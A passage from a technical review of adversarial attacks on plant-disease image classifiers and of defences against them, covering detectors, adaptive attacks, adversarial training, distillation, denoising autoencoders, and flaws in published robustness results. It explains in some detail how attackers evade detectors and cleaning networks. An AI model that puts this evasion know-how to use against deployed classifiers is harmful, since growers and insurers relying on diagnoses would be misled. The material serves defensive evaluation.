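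Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That makes studies comparable and is more useful than a single accuracy figure, but a leaf-diagnosis service would need to know the share detected at a much lower false-alarm rate. An AUC doesn't show how many attacks a detector catches at a particular false-alarm rate. In tests by Lu, Chen and Yu, one LID detector had an AUC of 0.94 on C&W images but caught only 65% of them at the threshold it used.

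### What to do with a flagged photograph

The simplest response is to ask the grower for a second photograph. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.5% would produce two in a row about six times a day among 250,000 uploads. An attacker who intercepts uploads would presumably alter the second photograph too, so the 25 real attacks would remain, and 80% of the repeated warnings would be correct. But the same phone, leaf and light may cause the same false alarm again, which would make the improvement smaller. A service can measure the improvement by asking for two photographs in a trial.

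The request for a second photograph should not include a diagnosis or suggest that the grower did something wrong, since the most likely cause is an unusual picture. If the service's operators suspect that users are altering their images, they should require the second photograph to be taken inside the app instead of accepting a stored file.

A photograph that fails twice can go to a plant pathologist. Sending every first warning to one would take about 42 hours of work a day, at two minutes for each of 1,250 images. The experts' time may also be better spent on ordinary errors. An app with the 73–74% accuracy that Plantix reports on field photographs would get about 66,000 of 250,000 wrong without any attack. Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can refuse to answer when it is uncertain. A service that sends its least certain diagnoses to experts would catch some ordinary errors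 and some attacks, but it would miss attacked images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

The calculation is different for insurance claims because there are fewer photographs, each may lead to a large payment, and an inspector may have to visit anyway. An insurer can use a flag to decide which claims to inspect first, but a flag is too weak as evidence to reject a claim.

### Attackers who know about the detector

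In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get past it. The attack succeeds on an image only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector lets it through. Luo and colleagues computed all their attacks on the classifier alone, so their scores don't measure what an informed attacker could achieve. None of the other leaf studies described above reports an adaptive test of a detector either.

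Carlini and Wagner ran such tests on ten detectors for general images and got past all of them, including the density and uncertainty detectors that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. The table gives their results for those two, with the average L2 size of the change an attacker needed.

| Detector and images | Detection when the attacker ignores the detector | Change needed without a detector | Change needed to evade it |
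|---|---|---|---|
| Density, handwritten digits | works | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Density, CIFAR-10 | fails | – | – |
| Uncertainty, handwritten digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On digits, the larger changes were beginning to be visible. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to evade the uncertainty detector was about five times as large as before, but still imperceptible. The informed attack succeeded on 98% of images.

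Density failed on CIFAR-10 even without an informed attacker, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4% of C&W images. The two teams used different networks and different versions of the attack, so its performance probably depends on both. Density's success on apple leaves may not carry over to another classifier.

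Carlini and Wagner attacked the two features separately, so it is unknown whether combining them would make the detector harder to fool on leaf images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites earlier work showing that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than the strongest defence in it.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the uncertainty detector failed, with 60% of the images still detected, and they succeeded only after reformulating it. Ma and colleagues' one attempt on LID failed on 95.7–100% of images when the detector used a single layer and on every image when it used all layers. They concluded that taking LID into account did not help the attacker.

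Athalye and colleagues traced that failure to the attack. LID depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the image changes, so the attack kept following misleading directions. They then got past LID with a non-adaptive attack, which ignored the detector but pushed images further past the classifier's decision boundary. These images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% within a budget of 0.015, or about 3.8/255. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Ma and colleagues had told them that LID was never intended as a defence. If it is used as one, on leaves or elsewhere, changing a setting in an ordinary attack can be enough to defeat it.

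### What a perfect detector would imply

Very strong detection results are also suspicious for a mathematical reason. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to ε could use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. Here, a system withstands changes if it labels the original correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version.

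The proof describes how to build the classifier. Suppose an attacker has changed a scab photograph x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be correct, so the classifier returns it. If the detector flags x̂, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture, x′. The search can't come up empty, because the original photograph is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whichever picture it finds, the distance to the original is at most

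$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector withstands every change of that size, so it can't have accepted x′ with a wrong label. The answer is therefore "scab". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr uses this construction to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, because the search would take far too long to run in a practical classifier. On CIFAR-10, a detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, and other researchers later broke many of those detectors. Tramèr doubts that a slow classifier could be that good,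 because robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computing time, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

This argument has less force against the apple-leaf results because their attack budget was so small. A detector that withstands every change up to 1/255 implies only a classifier that withstands changes up to 0.5/255. In an image saved at the network's input size, no pixel value can change by less than 1/255, so that classifier would have nothing to withstand. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out near-perfect detection at 1/255, but four standard attacks can't show that a detector withstands every change within that budget. A claim that a detector withstands every change up to 4/255 would deserve much more suspicion, because it would imply a classifier that withstands changes up to 2/255.

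### Does a detector still make attacks harder?

These tests assume that attackers have full knowledge, which most may not have. Miller and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the classifier is less likely to also know the detector, and that a stronger attack may be easier to detect. Their point about the attacker's knowledge applies to a plant disease service that keeps its detector on a server, but not to an app that runs both the classifier and the detector on the phone, where an attacker can copy them.

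Published tests only partly support the reply. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who had, instead of the real detector, one of the same type trained on different images. Attacks on digit images that evaded the uncertainty detector on one network worked on a second network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the change to the image was 15% larger. Against the density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training images did as well as one with all of them. PlantVillage is public, so someone attacking a leaf classifier trained on it could build a similar detector from the same photographs.

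Lu, Chen and Yu tested a LID detector against adversarial images computed on another network. On CIFAR-10, few of these images misled the target network. Even the C&W images pushed furthest past the decision boundary did so only 16% of the time, and the published rates imply that the detector caught about 38% of those that did. For images just past the boundary, it caught practically none of the 4% that misled the target. On digits, the strongest C&W images misled the target 95% of the time, and the detector caught about a third of them.

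So a detector can make an attack harder, but the effect ranges from none to forcing the attacker to make a change five times as large. For a leaf service, a tester could measure the effect by fixing the detector's threshold at an acceptable false-alarm rate and comparing attack success with and without the detector at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The test should cover an attacker who knows only the classifier, one who has trained a similar detector, and one who has the real detector. If the developer then changes the detector, the tester has to redesign the adaptive attack too, because the old one targets the previous version.

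## Making the classifier itself harder to mislead

A detector can prompt the user for another photograph, but it leaves the classifier as easy to mislead as before. Developers can also try to make the classifier identify the right disease in an altered photograph, either by training it on adversarial images or by putting a second network in front of it that is meant to remove the attack. Researchers have tried both on leaf photographs and report large gains, but some never attacked the finished system, and others may have attacked only part of it.

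### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ until the average loss on the training photographs is small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered photographs. The program works through the photographs in small batches, say 32 at a time. It attacks each batch, often with PGD, using the current weights. It then gives the network the altered photographs with their correct labels and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. PGD only approximates the maximum, so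 even when the training loss is low, some change within the budget may still mislead the network.

In the linear classifier described earlier, adversarial training moves weight from faint clues to strong ones. Suppose that one pixel value lies a distance d on the correct side of the midpoint between two diseases. A weight of size |w| on that value adds |w|d to the correct disease's lead, but an attacker who can change the value by ε can remove |w|ε. The value therefore helps under attack only if d is larger than ε.

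### Why it costs accuracy and time

A difference in lighting could make the scab photographs in a collection one step (1/255) greener than the black rot photographs. Nobody could see the difference, but a network could separate the two diseases well by averaging the 50,176 green values in each photograph. Each disease would lie half a step from the midpoint, so an attacker with a budget of one step could push any photograph to the other side. A lesion 40 steps darker than the tissue around it is much harder to hide. The hardened network would rely on the lesion instead of the tint, and would misdiagnose some clean photographs in which the lesion is small and the tint would have identified the disease.

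The accuracy lost in this example would not have helped in an orchard, where the tint doesn't exist. Some of the accuracy that networks lose on PlantVillage after adversarial training may be of this kind. Testing a network adversarially trained on PlantVillage with field photographs would show how much, but none of the studies below does this.

The increase in training time is easier to predict. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or 11 times as long for ten steps. FGSM uses a single step, so it doubles the time.

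Mwaibale, Mduma and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing detection of common bean diseases*, chose FGSM for this reason. They trained a vision transformer to recognise rust and anthracnose on bean leaves in Tanzania, which took about six hours on a data-centre graphics card. Training with three PGD steps made the network slightly more robust but took three times as long, so they considered FGSM the practical choice for places with little computing power. But by their figures FGSM saved only about 12 hours, and the developer has to train the network only once. After that, a hardened network runs as fast on a phone as an ordinary network of the same size.

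Training on FGSM alone also has a known failure, in which the network can reshape its loss around each training photograph so that one large step no longer misleads it but several small steps still do. A developer who then tests with FGSM will see high robust accuracy that disappears under PGD.

### Eight attacks on one small network

To judge a hardened network, we need to know how accurate both it and the ordinary network are on clean and on attacked photographs. Of the adversarial training studies covered here, only Echim, Tăiatu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability-Driven Leaf Disease Classification Using Adversarial Training and Knowledge Distillation*, report all four accuracies. They used a small convolutional network and an enlarged version of PlantVillage with 55,448 pictures in 39 classes, one of which contains pictures without leaves. The ordinary network was 97.75% accurate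 on clean photographs. They then trained eight hardened versions, each with a different attack, and tested each on that same attack.

| Attack used for training and testing | Ordinary network, attacked | Hardened network, clean | Hardened network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.6% | 80.0% | 56.1% |
| R-FGSM (random start) | 0.8% | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| FFGSM (random start) | 6.0% | 83.5% | 61.1% |
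| MI-FGSM | 0.1% | 77.2% | 51.3% |
| BIM | 11.0% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| PGD | 0.5% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| TPGD (compares probabilities, not labels) | 18.6% | 83.4% | 64.8% |
| EOT-PGD (averages several gradients) | 0.8% | 84.4% | 61.0% |

Hardening with seven of the eight attacks lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points. Hardening with BIM lowered it by only three points and gave by far the best robust accuracy, so Echim and colleagues call BIM the best of the eight. But a weak attack would produce the same pattern. The ordinary network still labelled 11.0% of photographs correctly under BIM, compared with 5.6% under FGSM and 0.5% under PGD. At equal budgets, BIM should normally do more damage than FGSM and about as much as PGD. If BIM had a smaller budget, or steps too small to use it up, that would explain why it did less damage, why training on it reduced clean accuracy so little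 and why the hardened network resisted it so well. The paper does not report budgets, step sizes or numbers of steps.

The 83.5% therefore doesn't show that training with BIM protects a classifier better than training with PGD. To find out, someone would have to attack the BIM-trained network with PGD. Echim and colleagues leave tests with different training and test attacks to future work. They also don't say whether they computed new test attacks for each hardened network. If they reused images made for the ordinary network, the last column measures how well those attacks transfer, and an attacker who targeted the hardened network directly could do better.

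Differences of a few points between the other rows mean little. EOT-PGD averages several gradients to handle networks that behave randomly, but the paper mentions no random element in this one, so EOT-PGD should be nearly the same attack as PGD. Yet the two hardened networks differ by almost ten points under attack, so either the settings differed or training the same network twice can give quite different results.

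Training with PGD hurt performance more on rare diseases. It lowered clean accuracy by 14 points but lowered macro-F1, which counts every class equally, by 23, from 97.0 to 74.1. The largest classes in this collection have over 5,500 photographs, while apple leaves with cedar apple rust are among the smallest. For a grower whose plants have an uncommon disease, the classifier's performance could drop much more than the overall accuracy suggests.

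According to the break-even formula from the discussion of threat models, the gains from hardening with BIM would outweigh the losses if attackers sent more than 4% of all photographs. For the other seven attacks, the threshold ranges from 18 to 29%.

### Studies that report no robust accuracy after hardening

You et al. added 10,000 adversarial images to their training set, about 17% of the enlarged set. They seem to have computed these images once and kept them fixed. This is weaker than the min–max procedure because a network can learn to label a fixed set of altered images correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones computed for its updated weights.

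Clean accuracy rose from 99.47% to 99.78%, which You and colleagues take as evidence that adversarial images improve the network. But the gain amounts to roughly five fewer errors, because their test set holds only 3% of the 54,303 photographs, or about 1,629. They also don't say which photographs they altered. If any came from the test set, the network was trained on near-copies of images it was then tested on. Most importantly, they report no attack on the retrained network, so they give no evidence that it resists GP-MI-FGSM any better than before, when the attack misled it on about nine images in ten.

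The bean study reports a larger gain. Its transformer was 99.40% accurate when trained with FGSM and 97.40% accurate without it, while a convolutional network trained with FGSM was 97.65% accurate. On 20,000 test images, the two transformers made about 120 and 520 errors, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This gain in clean accuracy is the opposite of what Echim and colleagues found, and adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy.

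The way the test set was built may explain it. Mwaibale and colleagues enlarged each of their four classes to 25,000 images with rotations, blur, FGSM changes and other alterations. The test set has exactly 5,000 images per class, a fifth of 25,000, so they probably split off the test images after the enlargement. If so, the test set contains altered copies of training photographs, and it may also contain FGSM changes that only one of the two transformers had learned to handle. The 99.40% would then measure neither accuracy on clean images nor robustness to attacks.

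Mwaibale and colleagues attacked both networks using FGSM with budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, or about 3/255 to 13/255. They report that accuracy fell moderately and that the hardened network always did better, but give no numbers. They also describe a test on photographs from farms, some showing mixed infections or pest damage, again without numbers.

### Training budgets in the grape and tea tables

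Two 2026 papers have tables that seem to show almost complete robustness at enormous perturbation budgets. One is Alam and Ahmed's grape-leaf study, whose results, as discussed earlier, suggest a failed or missing attack. The other, *TeaLeafVision* (Ahamed, Roza and colleagues, 2026), uses the same table layout and series of budgets for a DenseNet-201 trained on tea leaves.

| Budget | Validation accuracy, grape | Training rounds, grape | Validation accuracy, tea | Training rounds, tea |
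|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.66% | 3 | 98.96% | 41 |
| 0.10 | 97.97% | 13 | 98.96% | 50 |
| 0.12 | 97.97% | 5 | 99.15% | 21 |
| 0.14 | 98.03% | 4 | 99.10% | 21 |
| 0.16 | 98.09% | 13 | 99.12% | 23 |
| 0.18 | 97.84% | 8 | 99.03% | 49 |
| 0.20 | 97.84% | 24 | 98.72% | 35 |

The budget in the tea table, as in the grape table, is almost certainly a training setting, because the table gives a best number of training rounds for each budget. Both papers present these tables as evaluations of adversarial robustness, but neither describes altering the validation images, and accuracy should have fallen if the teams had done so. The tea networks' accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point, although a budget of 0.2 allows each colour value to change by 51 steps. By comparison, every network that Echim and colleagues hardened lost at least 11 points between clean and attacked photographs.

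Both teams probably measured accuracy on clean validation photographs. If so, the tables show that this training did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but they don't show how well the classifiers resist attacks. The lack of a drop is a little surprising at such budgets, and may mean that the adversarial images were weak or formed a small part of the training.

The tea figures are also inconsistent. The paper describes a validation set of a fifth of the 5,278 tea photographs, or about 1,056, so one photograph should change validation accuracy by about 0.09 points, yet two entries in the table differ by only 0.02. Either the validation set was larger than described or the figures are averages. The paper's text also gives the highest accuracy as 98.15%, at a budget of 0.1, but that accuracy isn't in the table.

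*Toward Reliable Tea Leaf Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning Model* (2026) uses 5,278 tea photographs, as *TeaLeafVision* does, and presents adversarial training as a way to make a model more stable. *Enhancing Tea Leaf Disease Recognition with Attention Mechanisms and Grad-CAM Visualization* (2025), which introduced a collection of that size, does name the attack used in training, FGSM. Its pretrained networks were frozen except for the last convolutional layer. Adversarial training can't change frozen weights, so most of each network would have stayed as sensitive to small changes as before.

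*An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for Reliable and Scalable Lemon Leaf Disease* describes its adversarial training as protection against noise and unseen distortions. This is a claim about image corruption, so the way to check it would be to test the classifier on corrupted images.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a larger network, the teacher, gives to each label. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the label alone, for instance that a scabbed leaf looks more like black rot than like rust. To make these smaller probabilities count, the developer divides all scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

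$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the scores used earlier (scab 2.0, black rot 1.5, healthy 0 and rust −1) become probabilities of 56%, 34%, 8% and 3%. At a temperature of 3, which Echim and colleagues used, they become 37%, 31%, 19% and 13%.

They wanted to fit a classifier on a small device. The student had 3.7 million weights and needed 15 to 25 times less computation than its teachers. Learning from a teacher raised its accuracy from 85.4% to between 88.9% and 90.1%, while the teachers scored 97.2% to 99.0%. The researchers never attacked the student. The small network in their attack experiments reached 97.75% without a teacher, so size alone does not explain the student's lower accuracy.

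Bappi and colleagues confuse the two experiments in a later table, where they compare their own 2026 defence with a ResNet-50. They report that the ResNet-50 kept 94.7% clean accuracy and 83.5% under BIM through adversarial training and distillation, but those are the small convolutional network's BIM figures, which were obtained without distillation.

Distillation has been tried as a defence in other fields, with discouraging results. In defensive distillation, the developer trains the network at a high temperature and then uses it at a temperature of 1. This makes the scores much larger without changing any diagnosis, so attacks that use −ln p fail because of the rounding problem described earlier. Carlini and Wagner computed their attack from the scores instead of the probabilities and misled such networks on every image they tried.

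Newer distillation methods use robust teachers or train the student on adversarial images. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, in *Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, combine several teachers to make a student more robust, and note that a gap between accuracy and robustness persists despite progress in adversarial training. A developer who distils a hardened leaf classifier for use on a phone should test the student against attacks too, because it has its own weights and may not have inherited the teacher's resistance.

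### Cleaning the photograph first

The second approach leaves the classifier F unchanged but first passes each photograph x through a cleaning network G, so the diagnosis becomes F(G(x)). G can be a denoiser, which estimates and removes unwanted changes, or an autoencoder, which compresses the photograph and then rebuilds it. Developers hope that the rebuilding removes faint attacks. They often train G on pairs of altered and clean photographs, minimising the average squared difference between G's output and the clean photograph.

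A small average difference isn't enough. If G removes 90% of an attack with a budget of 8/255, a change of 0.8/255 remains in each value. In the linear example, this remainder would lower scab's lead by 0.47, almost enough to overturn a lead of 0.5. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out.

In *Robust Denoising and DenseNet Classification Framework for Plant Disease Detection*, Zhou and Dera tested three denoisers on 17,306 images of citrus leaves and fruit in six classes. They trained the denoisers on FGSM and seven-step PGD images, with budgets between 0.01 and 0.1, and tested them on the same two attacks. The best denoiser, RIDNet, kept the classifier's accuracy between 89.7 and 92.0% under PGD and between 92.9 and 98.8% under FGSM.

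The highest FGSM figure is suspicious because an attack should not make diagnosis easier, yet the system never scored above 96.9% on clean photographs in the paper's printed results. One possible explanation is that FGSM computes its changes from the correct label, so the changes carry information about that label. A denoiser trained on thousands of such images could learn to use it. The paper doesn't specify whether the attacks took the denoiser into account. Attacks that did would produce different patterns, and the denoiser might lose this advantage.

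Removing noise from an image may not make the classifier more accurate. The denoiser RIDNet raised the quality of images with Gaussian noise from 20.4 to 43.6 decibels, a large improvement, but accuracy was 95.67% without it and 95.64% with it because the classifier already handled the noise well.

Zhou and Dera do report clean accuracy with a denoiser in place, and it fell only from 95.8% to 95.7%. But that denoiser was a RIDNet trained on ordinary noise. For the version trained on attacks, they show clean accuracy only in a graph. Overall accuracy also hides how poorly the classifier detects citrus canker. Before any attack, it recognized only 39% of the 148 test images of the disease. Missing that 39% too would lower overall accuracy by just two points, so a fall from 96% to 90% could include the loss of every correct canker diagnosis.

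### An autoencoder that works at several scales

Bappi has led two studies of autoencoders as a defence, both on 15 PlantVillage classes of pepper, potato and tomato. In the first, from 2025, Bappi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pairs of attacked and clean photographs. It raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 80.2%. They conclude that the defence doesn't sacrifice accuracy on clean photographs, but don't report that accuracy with the autoencoder in place.

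They later found that this autoencoder smoothed over lesion edges and faint discolouration, which the 2026 version is meant to preserve. It divides the photograph into patches and hides some at random. Three blocks of filters then detect fine edges, medium-sized spots and large dead areas, and a decoder combines these scales to rebuild the picture.

Its robust accuracy was 84.3% under FGSM, 69.6% under PGD and 71.1% under AutoAttack. As explained earlier, AutoAttack should have lowered accuracy at least as much as PGD. It probably didn't because Bappi and colleagues computed the attacks on the classifier alone. They may also have used a smaller budget for AutoAttack, since they state 8/255 for FGSM and PGD but only a "standard" configuration for AutoAttack.

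An attacker who has both networks would use the gradient of the whole system:

$$\nabla_x\, J\big(F(G(x)),\, y\big)$$

Attacking the autoencoder and classifier together needs no new method, because standard software computes the gradient through two connected networks as easily as through one. If the autoencoder also hides random patches when it is in use, the gradient changes from one run to the next, but the attacker can average it over several runs, as EOT-PGD does. Until someone runs this attack, the 69.6% measures only how well the system handles an attacker who doesn't know about the autoencoder.

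The clean accuracy of the complete system is missing here too. Bappi and colleagues report 98.98% for their method, but their results table gives that figure for the classifier without the autoencoder. A service can't tell which uploads are adversarial, so it has to rebuild all of them, and rebuilding may remove symptoms. The autoencoder's average squared error on validation images was 0.0096. If that is an average over pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the largest change the attack may make. The error may be smaller when no patches are hidden, but it is too large to assume that clean photographs pass through unharmed.

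The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of accuracy on clean photographs. On a mixture of attacked and corrupted images, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 65.2 to 85.6%. Accuracy was no higher than 84.3% on any of the three attacks, so it must have averaged above 85.6% on the corrupted images. Clean photographs should be no harder than corrupted ones, so clean accuracy is probably between 86 and 99%. If it is 95%, the autoencoder's gains would offset its losses on clean photographs when about one upload in six was attacked or corrupted to the degree tested. That share is implausible for attacks but perhaps not for blur and haze, so the autoencoder may be more useful against bad weather than against attackers.

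It is also unclear whether working at several scales helped. The 2025 autoencoder reached 80.2% on FGSM and PGD together, while the two 2026 figures average 76.9%. The earlier study doesn't report its attack budgets, so the newer version may have faced stronger attacks. Running both autoencoders on the same attacked photographs would show which performs better.

### What a robustness claim should report

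A claim that a leaf classifier resists attack should come with at least the following results.

| Result | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the complete system, with and without the defence | A cleaning network or adversarial training can cause more errors than attackers would |
| The share of each disease found, on clean and attacked photographs | Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a rare disease |
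| Robust accuracy with and without the defence, over all test photographs | High accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was weak |
| Results at several budgets on the 0 to 255 scale, up to one where accuracy is near zero | A curve that stays flat points to a broken test |
| Each attack's name, steps and step size, computed on the finished system | Attacks on an earlier network or on one part of the system overstate robustness |
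| At least one strong attack that played no part in training | A network can learn to resist one attack and remain open to others |
| The number of independent leaves tested and the spread over several training runs | Small gains may be chance |

All of this fits in one table and needs no new photographs. Most of the extra work is computing time for training and attacking six networks, three with the defence and three without. With 1,000 independent test photographs, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect most of the gains reported above. A paper with room for only two numbers should report the defended system's clean accuracy and its accuracy when every attack is tried on each photograph and a photograph counts as correct only if all the attacks fail.
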